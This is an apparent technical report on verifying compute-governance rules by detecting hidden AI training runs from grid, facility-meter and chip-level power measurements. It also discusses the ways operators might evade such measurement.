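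Bennitt (2025) announced in *From Data Centers to Crypto Facilities* that the energy data company Yes Energy was extending this kind of monitoring to large loads. Yes Energy's *Live Power* now covers some of the largest data centres and provides a new reading every 60 seconds. The company says its data are generally within 10 per cent of a validated reference, and within 1 per cent at some sites. Sensors can also find generating units missing from public records. Of the 240 units that Wood Mackenzie's *Japan Power Solutions* monitors directly, 71 do not appear in HJKS, Japan's public database of power station operations.

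At a 50 MW site, an error of 10 per cent is 5 MW, so the observer can easily tell whether the site is running. At New Carlisle, which could draw about 1,240 MW, the same error is 124 MW, nearly enough to power three threshold runs on H100s. The observer can probably measure changes at one site more accurately than its absolute load, because much of the calibration error stays the same between readings. But Yes Energy's *60-Second Power Grid Monitoring Technology for Better Decisions* (2026) warns that line outages and shifting flows can introduce new errors. Readings a minute apart also can't show the once-a-second rhythm of training.

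This method doesn't require the utility's cooperation, but someone has to place a sensor near the right power line and keep it working, which is much harder in a hostile country than in Texas. The operator can also bury the line, which weakens its magnetic field because the cables can sit closer together. Placing them 30 centimetres apart instead of 6 metres cuts the field at 30 metres to a twentieth, and a steel pipe around them would weaken it further.

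### Instruments that watch the whole grid

Ordinary grid telemetry updates every one to five seconds. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) describes two faster instruments. A phasor measurement unit samples voltage and current thousands of times a second, calculates their size, timing and frequency, and reports the results 30, 60 or 120 times a second. A waveform recorder keeps the samples themselves, but usually only for a short time after a disturbance triggers it. A common clock lets engineers compare readings from distant places.

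In the substation that feeds a data centre, such an instrument measures the site's current and therefore its power. This requires the utility's cooperation. Farther away, an observer can measure only the site's effect on the grid's voltage and frequency, but can do so from an ordinary wall socket.

An event on 22 July 2026 shows how large the effect has to be. After a fault on a line in northern Virginia, data centres switched to backup power in two waves. The local utility's preliminary count was 2,970 MW in the first wave and 1,099 MW in the second. PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 MW, and Wharton reports that the frequency reached 60.092 Hz. Ting detected the disturbance with its 1.4 million household sensors, some of them thousands of miles away.

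If the frequency started at exactly 60 Hz, it rose by about 0.024 Hz for each gigawatt of load lost. At that rate, switching off a 45 MW training run would raise it by about 0.001 Hz, much less than it normally varies. Smaller grids react more strongly, and their operators notice smaller losses. Owens, the founder of an energy data platform, lists four drops in data-centre load that Irish grid operators documented between 2022 and 2025, the smallest of which was 74 MW.

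### How a synchronous load could shake a grid

A load that rises and falls rhythmically can have a much larger effect than one that simply switches off. The generators on a grid turn in step, and the lines between them act rather like springs. After a disturbance, the generators swing slightly against one another at certain natural frequencies, called modes, many of which lie between 0.1 and 2 Hz. A simple equation for one mode is

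x″ + 2ζω_0x′ + ω_0^2x = F cos ωt,

where x is the size of the swing, ω_0 the natural frequency (times 2π), ζ the damping, F the strength of the pulsing load and ω its frequency (also times 2π). The swing settles at an amplitude of

A = F / √[(ω_0^2 − ω^2)^2 + (2ζω_0ω)^2].

If the load pulses at exactly the natural frequency, the swing is 1/(2ζ) times as large as for a very slow pulse of the same strength, or ten times as large when the damping ratio ζ is 5 per cent. At twice the natural frequency, the swing is a third as large as for the slow pulse.

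*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) simulates the effect of fluctuating AI loads on two standard test grids. Ko and Zhu put seven data centres of 1 GW each on a model of the western US grid with a total load of 60.8 GW. They treated 80 per cent of each site's load as steady and 20 per cent as fluctuating AI work, mostly one large training job that pulsed between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second. At the worst-affected generator, the frequency swung by about 0.2 Hz from peak to trough.

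When Ko and Zhu halved the generators' inertia (their rotors' resistance to changes in speed), the swing exceeded 0.4 Hz. In a third version, they replaced seven generators with renewable sources. This grid had the least inertia, but it swung less than the original because it no longer had an unstable mode near 1 Hz. On the north-eastern test grid, whose unstable modes were all below 0.5 Hz, three sites caused a swing of only about 0.1 Hz. Spreading the western sites out made the oscillations worse, contrary to what Ko and Zhu expected, because some sites were now close to a second mode at 0.85 Hz.

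The size of a power oscillation measured far from the site depends as much on the grid as on the load, so an observer can't use it to work out the size of a training run.

The simulated swings may also be too large. Both test grids already had unstable modes, so even a small disturbance could grow without a data centre. Ko and Zhu found that the western grid's frequency closely followed the data centres' demand at around 1 Hz, so the data centres drove that part of the oscillation. But they had no measured load from a site of this size, and a swing of 0.2 Hz every second would be about twice the jump of July 2026.

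### Oscillations on real grids

The recorded events are much smaller. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) examines one from July 2025 on the network of Dominion Energy, the main utility in Virginia. A data centre rated at 100 MW caused power swings of 10 to 15 MW about every 2.5 seconds (0.4 Hz). The paper reports no relevant effect at the nearest power station, which has a capacity of 700 MW.

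Over the site's first year, its rhythm changed from 0.7 Hz in the summer of 2024 to mostly 0.2 Hz, and the 0.4 Hz pattern appeared only after almost a year. Each pattern lasted at least several days. Changes of training job could explain these shifts, but Mishra and colleagues do not report what the computers were doing.

Other oscillations were related more to power supplies than to computing. Mughees and colleagues describe one at about 14.7 Hz that Dominion traced to a single data-centre campus. They suspect it came from the control circuits of the campus's backup power supplies or rectifiers. Zhao and Zhao (2026) consider the mechanism still unclear.

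In October 2024 the Texas grid operator recorded an oscillation from a large cryptocurrency mine. Chatterjee and colleagues report that a phasor unit showed swings of 25 MW at 7.5 Hz, while a waveform recorder at the same place showed 50 MW at 23 Hz. The phasor unit sent only 30 reports a second, too few to follow a 23 Hz oscillation, so the oscillation appeared at roughly the difference between the two rates. The unit's filters also made the swings look smaller. Phasor units should still capture the basic rhythm of training, because they work well between 0.1 and 2 Hz.

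In May 2026 NERC issued its most serious level of alert about computational loads. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports that the alert followed sudden load losses and "significant oscillations". According to Mughees and colleagues, the alert lists AI training and electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to cause forced oscillations. A forced oscillation that a verifier detects might therefore come from a steelworks rather than from AI training.

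Some utilities now want to limit the swings. Chatterjee and colleagues list a Texas proposal to bar sites from repeatedly changing their load by more than 10 MW within five seconds, and a 25 MW limit from the American Transmission Company in the Midwest. If training power drops by 30 per cent while the chips exchange results, as Ko and Zhu assume, the threshold run would swing by about 14 MW on H100s and 5 MW on GB300s. Only the H100 run would break the Texas limit, and neither run would break the 25 MW limit. Such rules give utilities a reason to keep detailed records at each connection, which a verifier could use, but they also encourage operators to smooth their load.

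### Finding the source

An S-75 crew could tell which direction jamming came from, but a single frequency sensor gives no direction because the whole grid shares nearly the same frequency. Voltage varies more from place to place. In July 2026, Ting detected the large voltage swings mostly in northern Virginia and Maryland, which narrows the search to a region with many data centres.

The strongest oscillation isn't necessarily nearest the source either. Generators that respond strongly to a mode can swing more than machines closer to the load. Mishra and colleagues therefore needed several steps to find the source of the 0.4 Hz swings:

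1. They broke the power flow on a heavily loaded line into its frequencies and found peaks at 0.4 Hz and its multiples.
2. They compared how strongly each nearby line and load took part in the oscillation. One of the data centre's two supplies stood out. The other normally carried half the load, but the site's load had temporarily moved to the first.
3. A line supplying the area swung just as strongly, so they also compared the timing of voltage and power. When a load causes the swings, the voltage beside it falls as the load draws more power. The data centre fitted this pattern.
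4. They checked a full day of records. Operators had noticed the swings after another line went out of service and suspected that the grid had become unstable. In fact the rhythm was there before the outage, which had merely pushed the power onto one remaining line.

They did this using recorders at four substations, a map of the network and the utility's history of the site. A foreign verifier with sensors in wall sockets would have none of these. Mughees and colleagues say that even grid operators generally cannot tell which of several neighbouring facilities contributes most to an oscillation.

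*Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes that the locations of large AI data centres, the possible sources of the oscillations, are known. That helps with declared sites, but an undeclared site would not be on the list of possible sources. Household sensors give only a rough clue to location. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers reportedly cause power problems in residential areas* describes an analysis in which the worst distortions of household power often occurred within 50 miles of a major data centre. A circle of that radius covers about 20,000 square kilometres.

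### Power generated on site

None of these methods works well if the site makes its own electricity. The grid supplies only

P_grid = P_site − P_gen,

where P_gen is the power generated on site. An operator who starts a training run and an extra turbine together can keep P_grid constant, and a site with no grid connection leaves nothing for these instruments to measure. A drop in grid load doesn't prove that the computing has stopped, either. In one simulation by Mughees and colleagues, a 2 GW campus switched to batteries and its draw from the grid fell by 1.98 GW, while its computers went on using 1.95 GW.

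But generators need fuel. To supply the 45 MW threshold run, gas turbines at 35 per cent efficiency would burn about 129 MW of gas, or roughly 300,000 cubic metres a day. The site would need a pipeline or regular deliveries of liquefied gas. Diesel generators at 40 per cent efficiency would use about 270,000 litres a day, which would take nine large tanker lorries to deliver.

Gas turbines also make the site hotter. All 129 MW of the gas's energy ends up as heat, nearly three times as much as the data centre alone would give off, and much of it leaves through hot exhaust stacks. The turbines can be conspicuous too, as the aerial photographs of Colossus showed.

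A data centre inside an existing power station would be harder to notice because the station already has fuel deliveries, hot exhaust and large cooling equipment. Wasil and colleagues list this placement as a way to evade energy monitoring. If the station generates 1,000 MW and diverts 45 MW to AI chips, its exports fall by 4.5 per cent. A line sensor with a 10 per cent error would miss that drop, while one with a 1 per cent error could detect it, but only if the verifier also knew how much the station was generating.

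## The rhythm of training in a facility's power

A verifier cannot tell from total energy use whether chips were training a model or answering requests. Several power readings a second might be enough to tell, because a large training run makes a site's power rise and fall in a regular rhythm, about once a second, and inference normally doesn't. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, published by Kimpson and colleagues in October 2026, describes a detector based on this rhythm. In simulations, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings. The researchers used simulations because they had no access to power readings from a real AI data centre.

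### Why the chips pause together

The computing phase of each iteration consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, which keep the arithmetic circuits busy, so a chip draws close to its rated power. The chips then exchange results, usually through an all-reduce, which adds up the proposed changes from all the chips and sends every chip the total. The arithmetic circuits have little to do during this exchange, and a chip's power can fall close to its idle level. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports such drops in Microsoft's production clusters.

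Thousands of chips slow down and speed up at the same moments because they all wait for the exchange to finish. Engineers try to overlap the exchange with computation, but most training jobs still have a noticeable pause at the end of each iteration. Saving a copy of the model to disk causes further dips, though less often.

The length of an iteration depends on the model, the batch size, the number of chips and the network between them. In the production data, power swung anywhere from more than once a second to once every few tens of seconds, with most of the swings' energy between 0.2 and 3 Hz. Ko and Zhu, whose model of training power Kimpson and colleagues adopted, chose a range of 0.5 to 1.5 Hz because grid operators had linked AI data centres to oscillations near 1 Hz. In Ko and Zhu's model, computing takes up 55 to 80 per cent of each iteration, and power falls by an average of 30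 per cent during the exchange.

A load that jumps between two levels is equivalent to a sum of sine waves, one at the iteration cadence and others at two, three and more times that frequency. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* gives their sizes. If the two levels are ΔP apart and the load spends a fraction D of each cycle at the higher one, the wave at h times the cadence has an amplitude of

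A_h = (2ΔP / πh) |sin(πhD)|.

With a drop of 30 per cent and D = 0.65, the wave at the cadence has an amplitude of 17 per cent of peak power, and the wave at twice the cadence has an amplitude of about 8 per cent. In a spectrum, which plots signal strength at each frequency, the cadence therefore appears as a narrow line with weaker lines at its multiples.

Inference servers also work in steps, but the length of each step varies with the mix of requests, and servers need not synchronise with one another. Mughees and colleagues show that measured chip power has irregular bursts during inference and repeated dips during training. Inference load also follows users' daily and weekly habits, but these cycles are far too slow to look like training.

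### Swings in step and out of step

Suppose a site has N chips, and the power of each varies by a typical amount a around its average. If they all rise and fall together, the total varies by Na. If they vary independently, some go up while others go down, and the squares of the variations add up instead:

σ² = a² + a² + … + a² = Na²,

so σ = √N a. For 10,000 chips that each vary by 200 watts, this makes 2 MW in step but only 20 kW out of step. The advantage of training over independent noise therefore grows with the size of the run.

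Even slight coordination matters at this scale. If ρ is the correlation between any two chips, then

σ² = Na² [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

A correlation of just 0.01 between chips raises the out-of-step figure from 20 kW to about 200 kW. In inference, the chips that serve one copy of a large model work in step, so groups of chips, rather than single chips, vary independently.

The available measurements are consistent with this. Vercellino and colleagues recorded the power of 16 H100s in four servers while the chips fine-tuned a language model together. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, analysed these records and found that the chips' power rose and fell almost perfectly in step, with a combined swing of 96 to 97 per cent of the sum of their individual swings.

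A single chip, in contrast, does not have to wait for others. Kimpson and colleagues found that the power draw of one A100, about 370 watts, varied by only a few watts with the iterations. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) shows the same effect at a larger scale. Single servers had less than 4 per cent of their power variance between 0.2 and 1 Hz, while racks of several servers that trained together had 30 per cent. The rack data come from a chart in Choukse and colleagues' paper that covers only 152 seconds, so the 30 per cent figure is only a rough estimate.

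### A simulated data centre

Kimpson and colleagues frame the verifier's problem as a choice between two hypotheses about a site that has declared only inference as its main work:

H_0: P_AI = P_inference + P_background

H_1: P_AI = P_training + P_background

Under H_0, the operator is honest and the main job is inference. Under H_1, a large training run has replaced the inference. The main job accounts for 90 per cent of the AI load in both cases. The background is four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, which have weak rhythms of their own, so a detector that reacted to any rhythm would raise an alarm at the honest site too.

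The length of training iteration i is

T_i = 1 / [f_0 g_i (1 + ξ_i)],

where f_0 is the run's basic cadence. The term ξ_i is jitter, a random variation of about 10 per cent that is different for every iteration. It blurs the line in the spectrum but leaves its centre in place. The factor g_i is drift, which Kimpson and colleagues added to Ko and Zhu's model. It changes slowly, so that an iteration much longer than usual tends to precede other long ones, and the line moves. In the simulation, the drift persists for around 50 iterations.

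Drift is likely in real runs. Every chip waits for the slowest, so one overheating processor or congested network link can slow the whole job. Kimpson and colleagues cite production measurements in which such problems reduced speed by tens of per cent for periods ranging from tens of seconds to hours. Daily temperature changes shift speed by another 1 to 2 per cent.

Ko and Zhu had no model of inference, so Kimpson and colleagues built one. It has a steady load, random fluctuations between 0.1 and 4 Hz, and a short burst for reading a prompt about every 12 seconds on average. They deliberately made the fluctuations large enough that the simulated inference has more power than training in the frequency range the tracker covers, so a detector can't succeed just by measuring how much the load varies. They also treated all the inference as one group of chips working together. At a real site with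 M independent groups, the fluctuations would grow only as √M.

The simulated meter takes 20 readings a second and adds random noise of about 0.5 per cent. A constant overhead complicates the energy calculation but not the detection of rhythm, because the software removes it by subtracting the average.

### Following a line that moves

Passive sonar operators have a similar task. A ship's machinery emits steady tones that can identify it, but the tones shift as the ship changes speed. In 1990 Streit and Barrett published a way to follow such a tone through noise, and astronomers later adopted it to search for faint, continuous gravitational waves. Kimpson and colleagues apply it to a power meter in four steps:

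1. Subtract the average from a five-minute record and cut the rest into 36 frames. Each frame lasts 16 seconds and overlaps the next by half.
2. Calculate the spectrum of each frame. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies 1/16 of a hertz apart, which gives 23 narrow bins between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
3. Compare each bin with the others in its frame.
4. Find the path through the frames, one bin per frame, that stays on the strongest line without jumping about.

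The comparison in the third step is

L_kj = ln S_kj − ln S̃_j,

where S_kj is the power in bin k of frame j, and S̃_j is the median over all the bins in that frame. A bin with median power gets 0, and one with ten times as much gets ln 10, or 2.3. If the whole site becomes busier and every bin rises by the same factor, L doesn't change.

The score of the whole record is

V = (1/N_t) max [ Σ_j L_{k_j j} − λ Σ_j |k_j − k_{j−1}| ].

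The maximum is taken over all possible paths k_0, k_1, ..., and N_t is the number of frames. The first sum adds up how far the path is above the median in each frame. The second counts how many bins the path moves between frames, and λ, which Kimpson and colleagues set to 1, is the penalty for each move. Dividing by N_t averages over the frames, so scores from long and short records are comparable.

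For example, suppose a training line has 20 times the median power, which is worth 3.0 points per frame. If the line moves permanently to the next bin, the path loses 3.0 points in every frame if it stays behind, but only a single 1-point penalty if it follows. If random noise instead gives a neighbouring bin 5 times the median power for a single frame, while the path's own bin is at the median, moving there would gain 1.6 points. The penalties for moving there and back would total 2 points, so the best path stays in its own bin.

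There are 23^36 possible paths, roughly 10^49, far too many to try one by one. The Viterbi algorithm, after which Kimpson and colleagues name their tracker, avoids this by keeping only the best path to each bin. If B_j(k) is the best total for any path that ends in bin k at frame j, then

B_j(k) = L_kj + max over k′ of [B_{j−1}(k′) − λ|k − k′|].

This takes fewer than 20,000 comparisons for a five-minute record and still gives the exact maximum.

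Every record has a best path, even one that contains only noise. A simulated inference trace, for example, scored 0.73. The verifier therefore needs a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues chose a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, meaning that 1 per cent of innocent records would score above the threshold, and this put the threshold at about 0.91. For each test they had only 200 innocent records, two of which scored above the threshold, so the true false-alarm rate could easily be half or double the intended 1 per cent.

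### Detection rates for undisguised runs

The tracker detected all 200 training runs both when the cadence didn't drift and when the drift had a standard deviation of 0.4 Hz. It detected 99 per cent at 0.8 Hz and 96 per cent at 1.5 Hz, which is more drift than anyone would expect from an honest operator's run.

Kimpson and colleagues compared it with a simpler test that looks for one tall peak at a fixed frequency. The simpler test detected 98 per cent of the runs without drift, 59 per cent with a drift of 0.1 Hz, and only 23 per cent with a drift of 0.4 Hz. It uses segments of about 51 seconds, long enough to separate frequencies 0.02 Hz apart. This fine resolution helps when the line stays at one frequency, but a drifting line spreads across many frequency bins and no longer forms a clear peak. A second fixed-frequency test never detected more than 3 per cent of the runs, because jitter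 alone blurred the line too much.

The Neyman–Pearson test, the best possible test for a given false-alarm rate, compares how probable the record is under each hypothesis. Kimpson and colleagues approximated it using the average spectra of both kinds of simulated site, which no real verifier would know. This approximation detected every run at every level of drift. The tracker therefore misses at most 4 per cent of detectable runs, although it assumes only that a line exists and moves slowly.

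### What the meter has to record

A meter doesn't give the power at an instant. It averages over a short window, and the length of the window determines which swings survive. Suppose a site draws 100 MW for 0.65 seconds while its chips compute and 70 MW for 0.35 seconds while they exchange results, which makes a cadence of exactly 1 Hz. Any window of one second then contains 0.65 seconds at 100 MW and 0.35 seconds at 70 MW, no matter when it starts. The average is

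0.65 × 100 + 0.35 × 70 = 89.5 MW

every time, and the swing has vanished from the record. A half-second window does much better. If it falls entirely within the computing phase, the reading is 100 MW, and if it includes the whole exchange, the reading is 79 MW.

More generally, averaging over τ seconds multiplies a sine wave of frequency f by

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|.

Averaging over a half-second window leaves 64 per cent of the amplitude of a 1 Hz wave, and averaging over a one-second window leaves none. At 0.7 Hz, a one-second window leaves 37 per cent, which explains why the tracker still detects some runs with such a meter.

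Detection also depends on the number of readings per second. A meter that takes one instantaneous reading each second samples a 1 Hz swing at the same point in every cycle, so it records a constant load. To measure a frequency properly, a meter needs more than two readings per cycle. With two readings a second, anything faster than 1 Hz appears at a false, lower frequency, so a 1.3 Hz cadence shows up at 0.7 Hz. This does not harm the tracker, which can still detect a line at the wrong frequency. But many meters filter out fast variations first to avoid such false signals, and these would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range.

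| Simulated meter | Training runs detected |
|---|---|
| 2 to 20 readings a second, no averaging | close to 100% |
| 1 reading a second, no averaging | 33% |
| 1 reading every 2 seconds, no averaging | no better than chance |
| 20 readings a second, each a 0.5-second average | 94% |
| 20 readings a second, each a 1-second average | 32% |

The equipment and software between the chips and the meter must also preserve the rhythm, and they may not. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that power-smoothing software at one site removed the training pulses completely.

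A power meter's accuracy matters less than its speed. In the simulation, fluctuations from inference have about 10,000 times the spectral power of the meter's own noise in the relevant frequency range. An ordinary industrial meter should therefore be good enough if it is fast.

The phasor units already installed in some substations are easily fast enough for the tracker. Parshall points out that even an ordinary billing meter samples voltage and current thousands of times a second, but stores only the total for each interval. Some newer meters can calculate power every second, which is still slightly too slow. Sending rapid readings from every meter would also overload the utilities' radio networks, though a verifier monitoring a few dozen large sites could install better connections there.

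### What it costs to hide the rhythm

An operator who wants to train in secret can try to disguise the rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated 46 combinations of eight kinds of disguise at different strengths. They assumed the operator knew exactly how the tracker worked, what its threshold was and what the meter could record. In 43 of the 46 cases, the tracker still detected training in at least 95 per cent of the five-minute windows. The fixed-frequency tests were far easier to defeat, since one disguise hid 88 per cent of windows from them without slowing the training.

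The strongest disguise Kimpson and colleagues found hid 73 per cent of windows from the tracker. It didn't slow the chips down, but the model learned less from the same amount of computation. To measure this penalty, they trained a small language model with 30 million weights on a single A100, with and without the disguise, and repeated each version three times. The disguised training needed 93 per cent more compute to reach the same prediction error. When they adjusted the training settings to suit each version, the penalty fell only to 81 per cent.

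If the penalty were the same for a frontier model, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need 1.9 × 10^26. On the 32,000 H100s in the earlier example, it would take 174 days instead of 90 and use 187 GWh instead of 97. That would be a serious handicap for a company racing its competitors, but a government that wanted the model badly enough might accept it.

The penalty might not be the same for frontier models, which are thousands of times larger than the one in the experiment. Kimpson and colleagues also searched only a limited set of disguises, so someone with more time and a large budget might find one with a smaller penalty. The tracker could also improve, but probably not by much. When Kimpson and colleagues added up the evidence from all possible paths instead of using only the best one, detection under the strongest disguise rose from 28 to 36 per cent of windows.

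### Adding up a day of readings

With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per five-minute window, a compliant site would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 windows. A verifier therefore can't act on a single alarm. But a training run lasts for weeks, and a disguised run that goes undetected in most windows may still produce more high scores than a compliant site would.

Kimpson and colleagues combine the windows as follows. They first compare each window's score with those of 5,000 simulated innocent windows. If n of those scored at least as high, then

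p = (1 + n) / 5001.

A small p means that an innocent site would seldom score so high. They convert p into a measure of evidence,

e = 1 / (2√p),

and multiply the values of e from successive windows. The alarm goes off when the product exceeds 1,000.

This conversion has a useful property. At an innocent site, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the average of e is

∫ dp / (2√p) = 1, taken from 0 to 1.

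The expected value of the product therefore stays at 1, however many windows the verifier adds. Ville's 1939 theorem then limits the probability that the product ever reaches 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The verifier can check the product as often as it likes and stop at any time without raising the risk of a false accusation. With an ordinary statistical test, repeated checks would raise that risk.

A window that scores higher than all 5,000 innocent ones has p = 1/5001 and e = 35. Two in a row give a product of 1,250, so an undisguised run can set off the alarm within ten minutes. An ordinary innocent window has an e below 1, and such windows each reduce the product by about 18 per cent when averaged on a logarithmic scale. It therefore takes around 18 of them to cancel one window with an e of 35.

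Kimpson and colleagues applied this test to 200 simulated runs with the strongest disguise. It flagged 44 per cent within an hour, 75 per cent within six hours and 87 per cent within a day, and missed the rest. It also raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days at innocent sites, a rate of 0.15 per cent, which is compatible with the intended 0.1 per cent.

For nearly all the runs that escaped, the evidence wasn't growing on average, so this test wouldn't have caught them however long the verifier watched. The windows of one run resemble each other, because its basic cadence and the background stay the same, and some runs are much harder to detect than others. If every window instead had an independent 27 per cent chance of detection, hardly any run could go undetected for a day.

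The theorem also assumes that the windows of an innocent site are independent of each other. In a real building, a faulty pump or a regular job with a similar rhythm could raise the scores for weeks, which would make the product grow even though the site is innocent.

### How far the simulations match real readings

All these detection rates depend on how closely the simulated power resembles that of a real data centre. Ko and Zhu took their training parameters from published measurements, and report that the results look similar to public power traces and to what data centre engineers have seen. They had no measurements of whole facilities to check the numbers against. The inference model has even less support, since nobody has compared it with measured traces. This matters most for the false-alarm rate, which depends on how realistic the simulated innocent site is.

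*Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reviewed 160 documents on how large computing loads behave on the grid. It found that almost all simulations of oscillations caused by AI workloads use invented load profiles or ones derived from the computers' own records.

One of the few exceptions is the data centre in Virginia whose load swung at 0.4 Hz. Cheerla and Yogarathnam attribute this rhythm to the site's computing work. The swings were 10 to 15 per cent of the site's rated load, compared with the 30 per cent drop in the simulation. At other times the load swung at 0.2 Hz, which is below the range the tracker searches, though the tracker might still have detected a weaker line at twice that frequency.

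Other sources also suggest that many runs take more than a second per iteration. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) uses iterations of one to ten seconds for training on H100s. A ten-second iteration produces many weak lines in the tracker's range, spaced only 0.1 Hz apart, which 16-second frames can barely separate. Kimpson and colleagues say the verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames. But longer frames would contain more drift, and each five-minute record would hold fewer of them.

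A further concern is that a threshold run would be only a few per cent of the AI load at New Carlisle, compared with 90 per cent in the simulation. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose the site runs a gigawatt of inference on 1,000 independent groups of servers, each of which fluctuates by 0.4 MW, the same proportion as in the simulation. Together they fluctuate by √1000 × 0.4, or 12.6 MW. This noise is spread over about 62 of the tracker's frequency bins, so each bin contains 12.6/√62, or 1.6 MW.

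The threshold run on H100s swings by about 14 MW, and the sine wave at its cadence has a typical (root-mean-square) size of 5.6 MW, which should be easy to see above the noise. The same run on GB300s swings by only 5 MW, which gives 2 MW at the cadence. This smaller signal could easily be lost in the noise, especially since jitter would spread it over more than one bin. Larger groups of servers would make the noise stronger, and inference with a steadier power draw would make it weaker, so only measurements at a real site can show whether the signal is detectable.

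Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on many chips with an external meter, but don't yet have the equipment. The nearest later test is Parshall's, from November 2026. Parshall wanted to detect small, secret clusters of 16 H100s among other customers on the grid, and added the recorded power of real training jobs to recordings from the Caltech campus's electricity network. The detector was simpler than the tracker. For each hour, it compared the strength of the variations in a range of frequencies with the usual level at that meter.

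When Parshall placed the whole cluster on one of the supply's three wires, or phases, the detector found the training in almost every hour, even at the campus's main supply, which carries about 5.5 MW. With the load spread evenly over all three, as in any large data centre, the pulse mostly disappeared. For one of the jobs, a fine-tuning run, the detection rate then clearly exceeded the false-alarm rate in only one combination of meter, setting and season.

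This task was far harder than the simulated one. The fine-tuning job swung by about 2.4 kW, which is 1 per cent of the load at the smallest meter and less than 0.05 per cent at the largest. Its iterations took about ten seconds, so the test didn't cover the once-a-second rhythm. The job recordings also came from the chips' own software, which averages over a second, so they contain hardly anything faster than 0.5 Hz.

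Parshall's false alarms may be more relevant to a verifier. The target was one a day, and the typical rate was close to that. But in 3 of 18 tests on single phases, false alarms were 7 to 13 times as frequent as intended, because the ordinary load on the campus changed from one week to the next. More recent calibration didn't help. A threshold from the week before did better than one from two weeks before in 16 of 34 cases, and worse in 16. If the load at large data centres changes as much, a verifier who calibrates the tracker in a quiet week could accuse an honest operator in a busy one.

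Experiments on real hardware using the verifier's own instruments have so far taken place much closer to the chips. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, detected hidden training with a probe on the supply cable of a single chip. But a single chip has no other chips to exchange results with, so it doesn't produce the shared pauses that a meter at the edge of the site would have to detect.

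## Current sensors and counters close to the chips

A sensor on one chip's power cable can record much faster changes than a facility meter, and its readings don't include the power drawn by neighbouring chips. Three studies from 2026 used readings taken this close to the chip to tell training from other work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the counters built into the chips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current probe clamped around a chip's supply cable. Kimpson used the same kind of probe to check whether a chip was doing only the work its operator had declared.

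| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Nine counters on the chip | External current probe | External current probe |
| Readings a second | 1 | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Hardware | Nine types of NVIDIA chip, up to eight chips at a time | One H200 | One H200 |
| Workloads | 162 kinds of training, inference and other work, 117 chip-hours | 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, 930 five-second traces | One small language model, idling and non-AI work, 23.4 hours |
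| Result | 98% of windows classified correctly | 97% of traces classified correctly | All 188 hidden training episodes detected |
| Main weakness | The operator's software reports the readings | The detector learned from a single chip | The check relies on an honest recording of declared work |

### Nine counters, once a second

NVIDIA's management software reports a chip's power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, memory in use, how busy the processor and the memory are, and the data traffic in each direction. Reading these nine counters doesn't slow the chip down or reveal any code, data or weights. Rahman and Tajdari cut the readings into windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculated 166 features for each, such as how much the power varied and whether it rose and fell at regular intervals. They then trained a random forest to classify the windows. It consists of several hundred decision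 trees, which each sort a window using yes-or-no tests and then vote on the answer.

The features need to describe changes over time because averages can be misleading. In a separate test on an H100, Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work, and 101 had the same ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic as training.

The forest classified 98.2 per cent of windows correctly. When it was trained on eight types of chip and tested on undisguised work on the ninth, it was right at least 99 per cent of the time. A forest trained only on a consumer graphics card did much worse, and often classified fewer than half of the windows from data-centre chips correctly.

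The false-alarm rate was 3.06 per cent. A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so a chip doing only permitted work would trigger about 88 false alarms a day. Like the facility-level tracker, this detector would need a rule for combining many windows before a verifier could act on its results.

Rahman and Tajdari also tested 20 families of disguised training. Each time, they left one family out of the forest's training data to test it on an unfamiliar disguise. On average it detected 92 per cent. In the hardest case, where the evader had studied an earlier version of the detector, it detected only 42.6 per cent. Disguised training spread over several chips was much easier to detect, at 99.6 per cent or more. That is encouraging, since a frontier training run needs thousands of chips, but the largest test used eight chips in one server.

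Training takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text, because calculating the weight adjustments takes twice as much as running the text through the model. Rahman and Tajdari therefore expect energy to remain a useful clue however good the disguises become. But neither the counters nor a current sensor on the power cable measures how much text a chip has processed, so a chip that trains on a third as much text may draw no more power than one that serves users.

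### Readings the operator could invent

The counters measure physical quantities, but their readings reach the verifier through the operator's software. The operator could send invented numbers, or replay readings from an earlier, permitted job while the chip trains a model. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that improving the classifier cannot solve this, because its input data would be false.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes how the problem depends on which parts of the system the verifier can trust. If neither the server nor the chip is trustworthy, there are "no guarantees of trusted telemetry or execution". If only the server is secure, it can protect the records it receives, but the chip that produces them remains a black box. NVIDIA's secure channel between the server and the chip protects confidentiality and offers basic sealing of the readings,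 but doesn't guarantee that the firmware's counts are accurate.

Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge this and list three things that a verifier would need before relying on the counters:

- a way of reading them that the operator can't tamper with;
- a digital signature on every reading, with protection against replays;
- proof that the monitoring program is the genuine one.

Kimpson and colleagues note that tamper-resistant ways of reading the counters don't yet exist.

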